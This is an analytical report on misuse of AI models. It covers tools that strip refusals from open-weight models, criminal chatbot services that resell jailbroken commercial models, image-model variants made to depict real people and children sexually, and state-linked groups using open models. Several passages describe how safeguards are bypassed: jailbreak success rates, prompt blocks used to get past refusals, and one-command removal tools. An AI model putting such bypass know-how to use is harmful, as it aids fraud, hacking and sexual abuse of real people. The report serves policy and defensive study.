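Defenders can also get help from AI companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities, and that they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The drawback, which Weidmann complains about, is that a company decides who counts as a defender, so a small firm or an independent researcher may never get access.

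The other main argument for leaving the models up is that deleting them is futile. Anyone who can run Heretic can replace a deleted model in minutes, at least for the smaller models it handles well, and some official models have safeguards so easy to bypass that attackers hardly need to remove them. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but if their figures are even roughly right, deleting derivatives of that model would barely hinder an attacker.

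However, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that although determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, offering the results to everyone is different. The evidence on convenience supports him. If programmers mostly choose whatever takes one command to install, then making uncensored models harder to find should reduce their use, even if they all still exist somewhere. Hugging Face couldn't achieve this alone, because far more of the surveyed applications mention Ollama than direct downloads from Hugging Face.

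Woodward also accepts that unrestricted models are useful to security professionals investigating vulnerabilities. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks and points out that nobody can control a model after its release. That lack of control is a good reason for hubs to act quickly, since redistributors will have already spread the model if a hub waits for proof of harm.

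A strict ban on modified models would also make their producers harder for researchers to study. Almost everything known about these producers comes from what they publish openly on one hub, and a ban would push some of them into private channels where nobody could count them.

Andy Arditi, whose research led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn. He would like a middle way between models that only the developer controls and models with almost no limits, so that users could customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A hub could attempt something similar by offering uncensored models only to people who identify themselves and explain their purpose. Copies would again be the weak point, because versions hosted by third parties don't necessarily require the login that the original publisher demands, as Sokhansanj notes in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. A hub would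 therefore have to apply the same conditions to every repackaged version. Because so few accounts make most of those versions, this is more practical than it sounds, at least until other people take over the work.

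## Criminal groups and the services they buy

A criminal who wants an AI model that doesn't refuse can tamper with an open-weight model, download a derivative that someone else has made, or rent access to a model on another person's servers. The rented model may be uncensored, or it may be an ordinary commercial model that the seller has jailbroken. Safeguards built into an open-weight model can stop criminals from tampering with it themselves. They keep criminals from downloading an uncensored derivative only if they also stop the hobbyists and companies that would publish one. They have no effect on criminals who rent a closed model.

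### The services of 2023

In 2023 sellers on underground forums began to advertise chatbots for criminals. *Malla* (Lin, Liao et al., 2024) collected 212 examples from that year, but only 14 were services for sale. The other 198 were chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, public websites where anyone can make a chatbot from an existing model. The chatbots' makers only had to write a prompt, which puts them in the lowest tier of Zhang's skill scale.

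The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services and identified the models behind seven. Six ran on OpenAI's closed models. One, FreedomGPT, used an uncensored version of Llama 2 that anyone could download. To identify three of the seven, including FreedomGPT, the researchers relied partly on a program they had trained to recognise each model's answers. The program had precision and recall of 87 per cent, and its results agreed with other clues, such as network traffic and a download link.

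The paper's list of five services built on uncensored models seems to conflict with this, but the paper also calls two older OpenAI models uncensored, though nobody had tampered with them. It lists a service called EscapeGPT under the same label, even though the researchers traced it to GPT-3.5. Three of the services stopped working when OpenAI retired the two older models in January 2024, so their operators evidently had no model of their own to fall back on. Two of the 198 free chatbots used a derivative model that its makers had fine-tuned on sexual material. FlowGPT offered that model, so the people who built the chatbots didn't have to download it.

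Some sellers delivered nothing. WormGPT, the best known of these services, took in $28,325 in about eight weeks, judging by payments to its cryptocurrency addresses. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and two other services and never received access, and other buyers reported the same experience with WormGPT. Sales figures therefore don't show that customers got a working model. Phishing emails written with the products that did arrive were easier to spot than ordinary ones. Volunteers recognised 78 per cent of them as phishing, compared with 69 per cent of ordinary phishing emails. Models have improved so much since then that this result doesn't describe the present threat, but the way sellers obtained their models is still relevant.

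### Applications built on uncensored models

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the 2025 study that counted uncensored models on Hugging Face, Lin and colleagues also searched seven online directories of AI products and found 188 web applications that advertise uncensored text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these applications, and 52 of those 65 offered at least one uncensored model.

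Most of the 52 applications are not tools for hackers or fraudsters. Sexual role-play is the largest category, with 37 applications, while 10 offer help with hacking or malicious code. Some applications are in more than one category. The figure of 52 out of 65 is also an unreliable estimate of how often such businesses choose uncensored models, because nobody knows what the other 123 applications run on, and 71 per cent of the 52 also let customers choose a closed model or one with its refusals intact.

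The operators mostly used models that other people had made. Muah.AI, a role-play service with more than 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 a month, ran compressed copies of two uncensored models under new names that hid their origin. The researchers identified the original models from users' conversations on Discord, a chat platform. However, the makers of at least two applications developed their own uncensored models, one for hacking and one for role-play and stories, and published them on Hugging Face. The makers of the hacking application present it as a cybersecurity assistant, so calling them criminals would be hard to justify.

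The study's evidence from underground forums relates more closely to organised crime, but there is little of it. Among 16,106 listings on three forums, the researchers found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative to the paid criminal chatbots, and one shared a program for this with a choice of four models. The guidance covers choosing and running ready-made models, so a newcomer who follows it learns how to run a model on their own computer (tier 2 of Zhang's skill scale) but not how to remove its refusals.

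The researchers searched the forums for the names of models they already knew. They would have missed any seller who renamed a model, as Muah.AI did, and anything traded in private, so thirty-two is a minimum. Some of the advertisements also name GPT-J, an old base model that never had refusals to remove, so a seller can truthfully advertise an "uncensored" service without having tampered with a model.

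### What "explicitly malicious" means on GitHub

10a Labs found far more applications by searching GitHub. Of the 1,643 that use or recommend an uncensored model, it classed 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It had no category for harmless applications, so a program that uses an uncensored model to summarise contracts would count as ambiguous at best. Programs for processing documents make up 16 per cent of the total.

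"Explicitly malicious" is a broad category too. It includes programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malicious software, but also any designed to produce content that exploits the absence of safeguards. Only nine of the 1,643 programs are dedicated generators of malicious software. Another 257 are cybersecurity tools, which criminals and professional testers might both use. As in the same survey's count of models, an AI model sorted the programs and nobody measured its error rate.

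The only human comparison comes from two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues, who reviewed GitHub projects and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 (6 per cent) to be malicious. All 14 were for role-play or stories with explicit or offensive content, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler, and none was for hacking. The difference from 10a Labs' 25 per cent may be partly real, because 10a Labs collected its data later and defined the category differently. But a fairly ordinary error rate could also produce it. If 6 per cent of the 1,643 applications were malicious, that would be about 100. A classifier that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in five of the remaining 1,543 would label about 409 as malicious, almost exactly the published figure.

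The classification supports the claim that programmers openly publish tools meant to exploit uncensored models, probably at least in the low hundreds. It can't show that a quarter of the people who use such models are criminals, or that anyone has committed a crime with these tools. Many of the projects seem to have few users. Together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), an average of seven each.

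In the cybersecurity tools and malware generators that 10a Labs examined, the harmful purpose comes from the instructions, connected software and interface that the programmer puts around the model. The programmers did not modify the model further. One GitHub user maintains a hacking chatbot and a malware generator that run on the same downloaded derivative.

### Rented models sold as criminal AI

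Several services that claimed to have their own criminal AI turned out to be reselling commercial models. The sellers of Xanthorox advertised a custom, self-hosted model that could write malware and phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) found that the operators had instead connected several commercial AI products, including Google's Gemini, to free software. Google then closed the accounts involved. Xanthorox had previously caused considerable alarm, partly because of a demonstration video that Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* dismisses as an advertising stunt.

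Kriminal is a more recent example. Its operators told buyers that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (the interface through which one program uses another). However, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code lists Grok, xAI's commercial model, as the main engine. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but does not show how the operators get access to it, and a service that supplies Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for specialised tasks. The last two are open-weight models, but the operators rented them like the rest and used a standard block of instructions to get past the refusals. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) dates the finding to 19 August and identifies ThreatDown as a division of the security software company Malwarebytes.

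Subscriptions to Kriminal start at $12.99 a month. Its operators advertise more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user. If those figures are accurate, most customers were trying it out rather than using it to run a criminal business.

The original WormGPT closed in August 2023. Rapid7, a security company, found that the tools now using its name share no code with it and are often thin wrappers around commercial models.

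Criminals can also skip the branded services and buy stolen or shared access. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a thriving black market in API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid account. Sophos, a security company, has seen forum users sell access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Researchers at Okta, which makes login software, found more than half a dozen advertisements for illegal access to AI models, according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). Poison Claude's operator can read every customer's prompts, which might lead a careful criminal to prefer running a model on their own computer.

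The best evidence about working criminals, rather than the people who sell to them, comes from the tools they leave behind. In November 2025 Google's analysts examined a set of fake web pages for stealing cryptocurrency passwords and linked part of the activity to a known group of financially motivated criminals. Traces in the code indicated that the pages had been built with Lovable, a commercial AI service for making websites. A request for such a page may look innocent, so the group might not have needed to get past any refusals.

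Google concludes that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on established ones such as Gemini. This conclusion is very convincing for Xanthorox, because Google could see the accounts. It is weaker for criminals in general, because Google can monitor its own services but can't observe people who run downloaded models at home in the same way.

### What Sophos found behind Luciferus

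Luciferus may be an exception to this pattern. On 24 August 2026, researchers at Sophos noticed an advertisement for the service on Exploit, a hacking forum. The seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude and claimed that it ran on a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* that Sophos could not verify this claim. The researchers think, with low confidence, that the service is built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family.

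Sophos found that the service complies with at least one malicious request. The researchers obtained access to the cheapest tier and asked for a simple malicious program. They received source code with an explanation in Russian but did not run the code to see whether it worked. The test shows that refusals were absent or easy to get past, but not why, since a jailbroken commercial model could have given a similar reply.

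If Sophos is right about Qwen, the operator could have fine-tuned or abliterated an official version, downloaded one of the thousands of existing derivatives, or left the weights unchanged and used a prompt. The operator would be a producer only in the first case. Sophos warns that many supposedly proprietary services probably use fine-tuned open models, special instructions or software that coordinates other models.

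Besides subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, the seller advertises a private model trained on the buyer's own data. If this offer is real, it matters a great deal, because criminals who can't tamper with a model themselves could pay the seller to do it. But the service's website doesn't mention this option and lists different prices for the ordinary subscriptions, so there is no good reason yet to believe that anyone has bought it.

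### Official warnings

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, based on incidents reported by organisations in several sectors. It blames the spread of ready-made attack software that AI models can operate, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, quoted in Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, also describes attackers who delegate more of the work to machines.

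But the NCSC's phrase refers to open models, not modified ones, so its warning would also cover a criminal using a model as published. Attackers may not need a modified model for hacking, since the official versions of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 showed little resistance in tests.

Knowing which attack software a criminal used doesn't help much either. Martin mentions a framework called Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission. Such software can generally work with more than one model, so identifying it doesn't reveal which model the attackers chose, let alone whether someone had removed its refusals.

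In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own offensive models, and everyone else to use off-the-shelf ones, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. That is plausible for building a model from scratch, but removing refusals from an existing model now takes a tiny fraction of the resources, so the assessment doesn't imply that criminals can't tamper with models.

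### Ranking the evidence

These sources differ in how directly their authors could observe the model in use. The table below ranks four kinds of evidence by how well they can show whether criminals use tampered models and who tampered with them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model file recovered from a criminal's equipment | Which model the criminal had, and perhaps who modified it | Investigators need access to the equipment | None of the cases above |
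| A provider's account records, or a product's code or network traffic | Where the service gets its answers | Misses models that people run privately | Xanthorox, Kriminal, seven of the 14 services from 2023 |
| A security company's inference | A probable family of models | Often depends on undisclosed methods | Luciferus |
| A forum advertisement | What sellers think buyers want | Sellers exaggerate and sometimes deliver nothing | MessiahGPT |

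MessiahGPT is typical of the last row. Its operator advertises an unrestricted AI for ransomware and phishing. Ticong (2026) reports in *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* that researchers at the security company Trellix could not verify any of the claims about the model. Xanthorox and Kriminal are reasons to doubt such claims by default. The advertisements are better evidence of demand than of what the models can do, because sellers would be unlikely to keep promising models without refusals if nobody wanted them.

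A recovered file would be especially valuable because an investigator could compare its checksum with those of public models. A match would show that the criminal had downloaded the model. A file that matched nothing would be harder to interpret, since the criminal might have modified it, only compressed it, or downloaded a version that has since disappeared. Among the cases above, FreedomGPT comes closest to providing this kind of evidence, since its makers linked to the uncensored model they used.

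The second row is biased towards groups that rent models, because rental companies keep records, whereas ThreatDown points out that a model run locally leaves nothing for anyone to monitor. Suppose that 60 criminal groups rent models and 40 run their own, and that investigators identify the model used by half of the renters but only a tenth of the others. They would report 30 renters and four groups with local models, so 88 per cent would appear to rent when the true share was 60 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rates, but the rate must be higher for renters.

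ThreatDown also reports more than 22 million downloads in 30 days of models labeled as lacking safeguards. This figure has the usual problems of download counts and doesn't measure how many of the downloaders were criminals. Still, it is a reminder that much use happens where companies like Google can't see it.

### Producers or end users

Most criminals who use AI probably don't modify models themselves. The forum guidance is about running ready-made models, the malicious applications on GitHub use models that other people modified, and several sellers who claimed to have their own models had none. Criminals also gain little by removing a model's refusals themselves when a hobbyist has already published a version without them. The hypothetical fraud group in the earlier example, which has one member who can run a model and nobody who can modify one, may be more skilled than the typical customer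 of these services.

It is much less clear what share of criminals use downloaded derivatives, open-weight models as published, or rented commercial models. Most documented cases involve rented models, but the detection bias could account for much of that. The proportions could also change quickly. If closed-model companies get better at blocking jailbreaks and resold accounts, some of their criminal customers will presumably move to open models, which no company can patch or switch off. Markovic cites this lack of company control as a reason services like Luciferus can last longer than jailbroken versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

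Lack of skill may not keep criminals from removing safeguards themselves. Much of the evidence about their skills predates Heretic, which runs with one command, and a criminal who can follow a forum guide can probably use it. Criminals have had little reason to do so while they can download models that others have modified. That would change if hubs effectively removed those models, or if criminals wanted a model with knowledge or behavior that no hobbyist wanted to add.

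Recovered models that match no public derivative would be the strongest reason to revise the judgement, particularly if investigators also found training data or tampering software on the same computers. A single case would show only that some group had the skill, but similar finds from several unrelated groups would be hard to dismiss. Another reason would be a forum market in custom fine-tuning, with buyers confirming that they had received working models. Most criminals would then still be end users, but their suppliers would be professionals with a reason to keep their models private, so counts of public derivatives would no longer give a developer much idea of what criminals could do.

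## People who adapt image models to make abusive sexual images

People who use image models to make sexual pictures of real people leave far more evidence than criminals who run modified text models at home, who may leave none. The pictures circulate, victims recognise themselves, hotlines count what they find and courts convict offenders. Some offenders also publish their adapted models, which researchers call variants, often naming them after the person depicted.

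The people who do this fall into two groups, which may overlap. One makes fake sexual images of adults, mostly women, and the other makes images of child sexual abuse. The second group's images are illegal in more places, so its members hide more carefully, and most of the evidence about them comes from hotlines and the police.

### Why it takes so little

A general image model has already learned what faces, bodies and rooms look like, so someone who wants pictures of a particular person only has to add that person's appearance, usually with a low-rank adapter. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that a few dozen photographs, a home computer and less than an hour can be enough, and that there are many public tutorials.

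Adding knowledge to a text model, such as biology that was filtered out of its training data, is harder than other kinds of tampering. Adding it to an image model for this purpose is easy because the training material is ordinary photographs, which may be on a public social media page, and the maker can judge the result by looking at it. Many makers don't even have to remove a safeguard, because they can run an open-weight model without the filters that closed image services apply.

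Skill still affects quality. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and works to get it taken down, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that production has shifted from technical specialists to ordinary users, but there is still a market for offenders who use the tools well.

### Variants on public sites

Hawkins and colleagues counted the model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Uploaders use the tag almost entirely for photorealistic depictions of real people. They found 34,439 variants, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024, with 14.9 million downloads in total. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a better family of open-weight image models came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. In a closer study of about 2,000 variants on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96 per cent depicted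 women. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

It is unclear how many of these variants people used for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of them "sexy" and well under 1 per cent "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). But Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide that purpose. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate any images, so they could not check what the variants produced.

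The variants came from 2,804 accounts. Half (1,397) had uploaded only one, one account had uploaded 975, and the remaining 1,406 averaged 23 each. The overall average was 12, while producers of uncensored text models averaged about three originals each. The difference is probably because many people can use the same uncensored text model, but each new person depicted requires a new image-model variant. Money doesn't explain the output, since tips on the site totaled roughly $1,500, or about four cents per variant.

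### Variants of children

Hawkins and colleagues found no variants on Civitai designed to produce photorealistic images of children, which the site prohibits, but such variants exist elsewhere. In December 2025, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation examined one forum on the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity. The forum offered 202 models, including some made to depict identified victims of abuse, child actors and young sports stars. In 2024, the charity saw one person share links to models of 128 victims, and its analysts believe that person is still active.

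Makers on these forums mostly give their work away and gain a reputation for it, while sellers on the ordinary web advertise images and courses. Forum users tend to avoid hosted commercial services because they fear the provider could identify them. They still prefer open-weight models, which they can run privately.

The 202 models are less than one per cent of the number Hawkins and colleagues found on Civitai, but the comparison is weak because the analysts looked at one forum and can't see what people exchange in closed groups or over encrypted connections.

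### What the hotline figures measure

The Internet Watch Foundation assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, a rise of 14 per cent (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). In the newest figures, from October 2026, analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026). These figures cover still images only, so they can't be compared with the 8,029, which includes videos (InternetUA, *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми*, 2026).

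| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not included |
| Reports containing realistic AI imagery | 193 | 491 | Not included |

The first figure is an estimate, made by working back from the 14 per cent rise and subtracting the 13 videos. The 2025 figures for images and videos add up to 74 fewer than the published total, for no obvious reason. If the estimate is right, still images fell by about a third in 2025 while videos rose sharply, and then images rose again. The number of people making them probably did not change in the same way. Makers may have switched to video, or analysts may have found a few large collections in some years but not others.

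Image counts call for caution because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Counting reports avoids part of this problem. There were 491 reports of AI-generated imagery in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). That is about 0.16 per cent of the 311,610 reports of all kinds that the charity confirmed that year, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025*. The true share is probably higher, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only when its source or attached data indicates this.

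Children are also reporting more suspected fakes. A British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Both figures include fakes made with any kind of image editing.

None of these figures shows how often the maker adapted a model.

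### Who the courts have convicted

Some offenders have one known victim and others have many. In October 2026, the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law avoided jail after making and distributing explicit AI images of one teenage girl (IBTimes UK, *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail*, 2026). The first person sentenced under the American Take It Down Act got 15 years for crimes that involved many victims, threats of violence, and both real and AI-generated images (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). A South Dakota man who admitted using AI got 12 years (News Radio KOTA, *Man Sentenced to 12 Years for AI-Generated Child Pornography Crimes*, 2026), and a Utah man got five years for possession alone (US Department of Justice, *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment*, 2026).

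Others sell images or access to a service that generates them. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court convicted in 2024, used a commercial 3D graphics program with an AI function to turn everyday photographs of real children into abuse images, selling some and giving others away. 法治日报's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a Chinese court jailed six people for between three years and one month and three years and ten months over a paid sexual chatbot and image service. The case concerned obscene material in general. Customers generated more than 370,000 still images and paid about $24,000, or roughly six cents an image. The group's leader had been a core AI programmer at a large games company, but the group got past the model's restrictions mainly by rewriting the model's instructions.

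Neither Nelson nor the Chinese group is known to have changed a model's weights, so they resemble the sellers of criminal chatbots who were found to be using other companies' products. Convictions are a poor guide to who adapts models, because prosecutors usually need to prove that a defendant made, shared or held the images, whatever tool produced them.

### Makers and users

Users almost certainly outnumber makers by a wide margin. The Civitai figures average about 5,300 downloads per uploader. If the average downloader took 50 variants, there were about 300,000 downloaders, or around 100 for every uploader. If the average was 500 variants, there were still about ten downloaders for every uploader. On the dark web, popular threads about developing these models have tens of thousands of views, and one maker has received more than 3,000 thanks on a single forum. Some visitors ask for models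 instead of making them. The Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024) describes one who asked whether anybody had yet trained a model of a particular survivor.

Many more people make these images without ever handling a model file. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and the user only has to upload a picture. In a Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls came forward as victims, and investigators identified 11 boys who had helped to make or circulate the images. In South Korea's deepfake crisis of 2024, more than 80 per cent of those arrested were teenagers. According to a study in 11 countries by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in a year. The 34,439 variants on Civitai can't account for that number, because apparently none was designed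 to produce photorealistic images of children.

People can also make abusive sexual images without adapting a model, by using mainstream services with weak safeguards. In January 2026 the Guardian reported a study's estimate that xAI's Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

The count of makers is still too low because it leaves out everyone who adapts a model without publishing it. Someone who wants sexual images of a colleague or classmate has no audience for the adapted model and good reasons to keep it private.

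### Laws against the tools

Most laws against abusive sexual images punish people for the images themselves. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image-generator for child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. It therefore covers producers, redistributors and end users. The definition includes programs, electronic files and services, but only if somebody has made or adapted them for this use, so it excludes ordinary image models. People have a defence if they had no reason to suspect what a file was. A site's operator commits no offence by storing a user's file if they didn't know what it was and remove it promptly after finding out.

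Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but this offence takes effect only once ministers set a start date. In late August, it was still marked as not in force in the official text. A government spokesperson quoted by InternetUA in October nevertheless described such models as already banned. It is too early to look for an effect on the number of variants.

British law on images of adults has moved faster. Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, has been an offence since 6 February under *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists measures on tools for faking intimate images among those that took effect in June. The Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

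Most other countries lag behind in outlawing the tools. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, no American federal law explicitly criminalised AI tools for generating abuse images as of March 2026, although 45 states had outlawed AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images. One federal district court had ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of such images. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise fine-tuning, possessing or distributing models designed to produce abuse images.

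### What the platforms achieved

Civitai's different rules for images of children and of real adults provide something close to a natural experiment. In 2024 the site banned photorealistic depictions of children and enforced the ban. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery, and removing five to ten such models a month. It also banned sexual images of real adults, but allowed models that could make them as long as the example pictures were acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues found no models optimised for child abuse imagery on the site, but 34,439 model variants depicting real people. Criminal law must explain part of the difference, since few people would openly upload a model for making child abuse images. Still, a hub that checks uploads can evidently keep most banned models off its own site.

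Hugging Face had a stricter written rule than Civitai, prohibiting content published without the consent of the people represented. It still hosted nearly 200 model variants depicting real people, compared with almost 1,900 in the matching sample from Civitai. After a later mass deletion at Civitai, some variants reappeared on Hugging Face, which suggests that removal reduces supply without ending it.

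Payment companies can put pressure on a site or paid app that depends on card payments, but they have much less influence over the makers, who earn almost nothing. New platform rules may not reach the makers either. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) reports that the British regulator Ofcom proposed tougher duties in November 2026, with fines of up to 10 per cent of global revenue. These duties concern abuse material on platforms and do not cover a model on somebody's own computer.

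### How far the comparison with text models goes

Once tools and tutorials were available, thousands of people adapted image models within about two years, but most people preferred to download somebody else's work or use an app. Half of the Civitai uploaders published only one variant, almost the same share as among users of Heretic. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both cases suggest that developers should expect an easy tool to attract many people who try it once and a smaller group who keep going.

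The comparison between image and text models is least reliable for dangerous knowledge. Someone who adapts an image model can collect the training material in an afternoon and see at once whether the adaptation worked. Someone trying to restore biology knowledge that was filtered out of a text model's training data can do neither, so the ease of making image model variants is weak evidence of how many people could restore that knowledge.

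An offender who wants sexual images of a private person, such as a neighbour, is unlikely to find a published model variant that depicts them. The offender has therefore had to make one or find someone who will, unlike a fraudster, who can use a text model whose refusals someone else has already removed. The law can also treat these models differently, because a model made to depict child abuse has no legitimate use for an ordinary owner, while an uncensored text model has many.

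People who make these images already have less need for a separate variant of a model. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that some newer image models can produce a convincing likeness of a child from a single picture, without further training. The number of people adapting models could therefore fall while the number of victims rises.

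## State programs and the groups that work for them

Governments have the staff, money and time to remove any safeguard that a hobbyist can remove, but there is little public evidence that they have done so. Each known case rests on up to three claims: that a state was behind the activity, that the group used a particular open-weight model, and that somebody had weakened the model's safeguards. A claim is "confirmed" if records, code or the people involved show it directly, "assessed" if analysts judge it likely from indirect evidence, and "inferred" if it only follows from what is usual or plausible.

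### CopyCop

CopyCop is a pro-Russian network of fake news sites. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) attributes about 300 websites created that year to the network. The sites mostly publish real news rewritten by a language model, so they look like ordinary local outlets when the operators use them to plant a fabricated story.

Recorded Future, a security company, says John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Moscow research centre and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It relies on the US Treasury and the Washington Post for the claim that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's AI servers.

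The company also thinks it very likely that the operators run an uncensored model on their own servers. It has four main pieces of evidence:

- An article on one of the fake sites in February 2025 still contained remarks by the model, including that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- At a round table in Moscow the month before, Dougan complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news". He mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning.
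- In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that calls Ollama, the program for running models locally.
- A server address linked to Dougan displayed the login page of a chat program that people often use with self-hosted models.

Dougan enjoys provoking the researchers who follow him, so his own statements deserve some caution, but the script and the login page support them.

The evidence for the exact model is much weaker. Recorded Future looked for a version of Llama whose knowledge ended at about the right time, settled on one with 8 billion parameters, and named the two most popular uncensored versions of it on Hugging Face and in Ollama's library. In its summary, Recorded Future says both are "likely" in use, but in the detailed analysis it says only that one is "potentially" in use. It also gives the base model as Llama 3.1 in the analysis, although both versions are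 named after Llama 3. Popularity is a reasonable guide to what somebody would download, but it doesn't rule out the many less popular versions.

If the guess is right, the GRU paid to run a model that hobbyists had already modified. Both versions can be downloaded for free, so CopyCop's operators would be end users, like most criminals. Fine-tuning on TASS articles would make Dougan a producer as well, but Recorded Future doesn't report that he received the articles or trained anything on them. Such training would have been meant to change the model's political slant rather than to remove its refusals.

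The operators may not have needed an uncensored model. Any chatbot can rewrite a news story, and Dougan complained about Western bias, not about refusals. Recorded Future suspects that removing refusals made the model worse at following instructions, which would explain the stray remarks and badly formatted output on the sites. But a model this small makes such mistakes anyway, so the uncensoring may not be the cause.

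### ChatBIT, LameHug and DeepSeek

In an older case, ChatBIT, people linked to a state did change the weights themselves. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama to answer military questions. The researchers had described the work themselves in a paper that June, but did not say whether the army had put the model into service. They aimed to add military knowledge and used a small training set of about 100,000 dialogue records. The case shows that researchers linked to the Chinese military could fine-tune a model by 2024, but it doesn't show that they removed any refusals.

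Other state hackers have used an open-weight model without changing it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that sends plain-language descriptions of tasks to a Qwen model hosted through Hugging Face and runs the commands it gets back. The team linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a GRU hacking group. A request for commands that list a computer's hardware and files looks like ordinary system administration, so the hackers had no refusals to remove. Another program, HONESTCUE, works similarly with Google's closed Gemini model, but Google Threat Intelligence Group has not linked it to any known group and suspects one person or a small team.

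In 2026 several reports described Chinese hackers using DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that, according to the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5, state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. But NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* notes that the firm could not always tell which model the hackers had used. The rise may also have had other causes.

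Researchers at Hunt.io provided better evidence about the model in June 2026, when they found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, attack scripts and the attackers' logs. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attackers used DeepSeek and Claude Code to adapt exploits, find ways past defences and write phishing pages. They targeted government bodies in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan, which suggests espionage, but they also attacked financial companies. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a similar campaign against Asian organisations by an attacker who spoke Chinese, which is not evidence that the attacker worked for the Chinese state.

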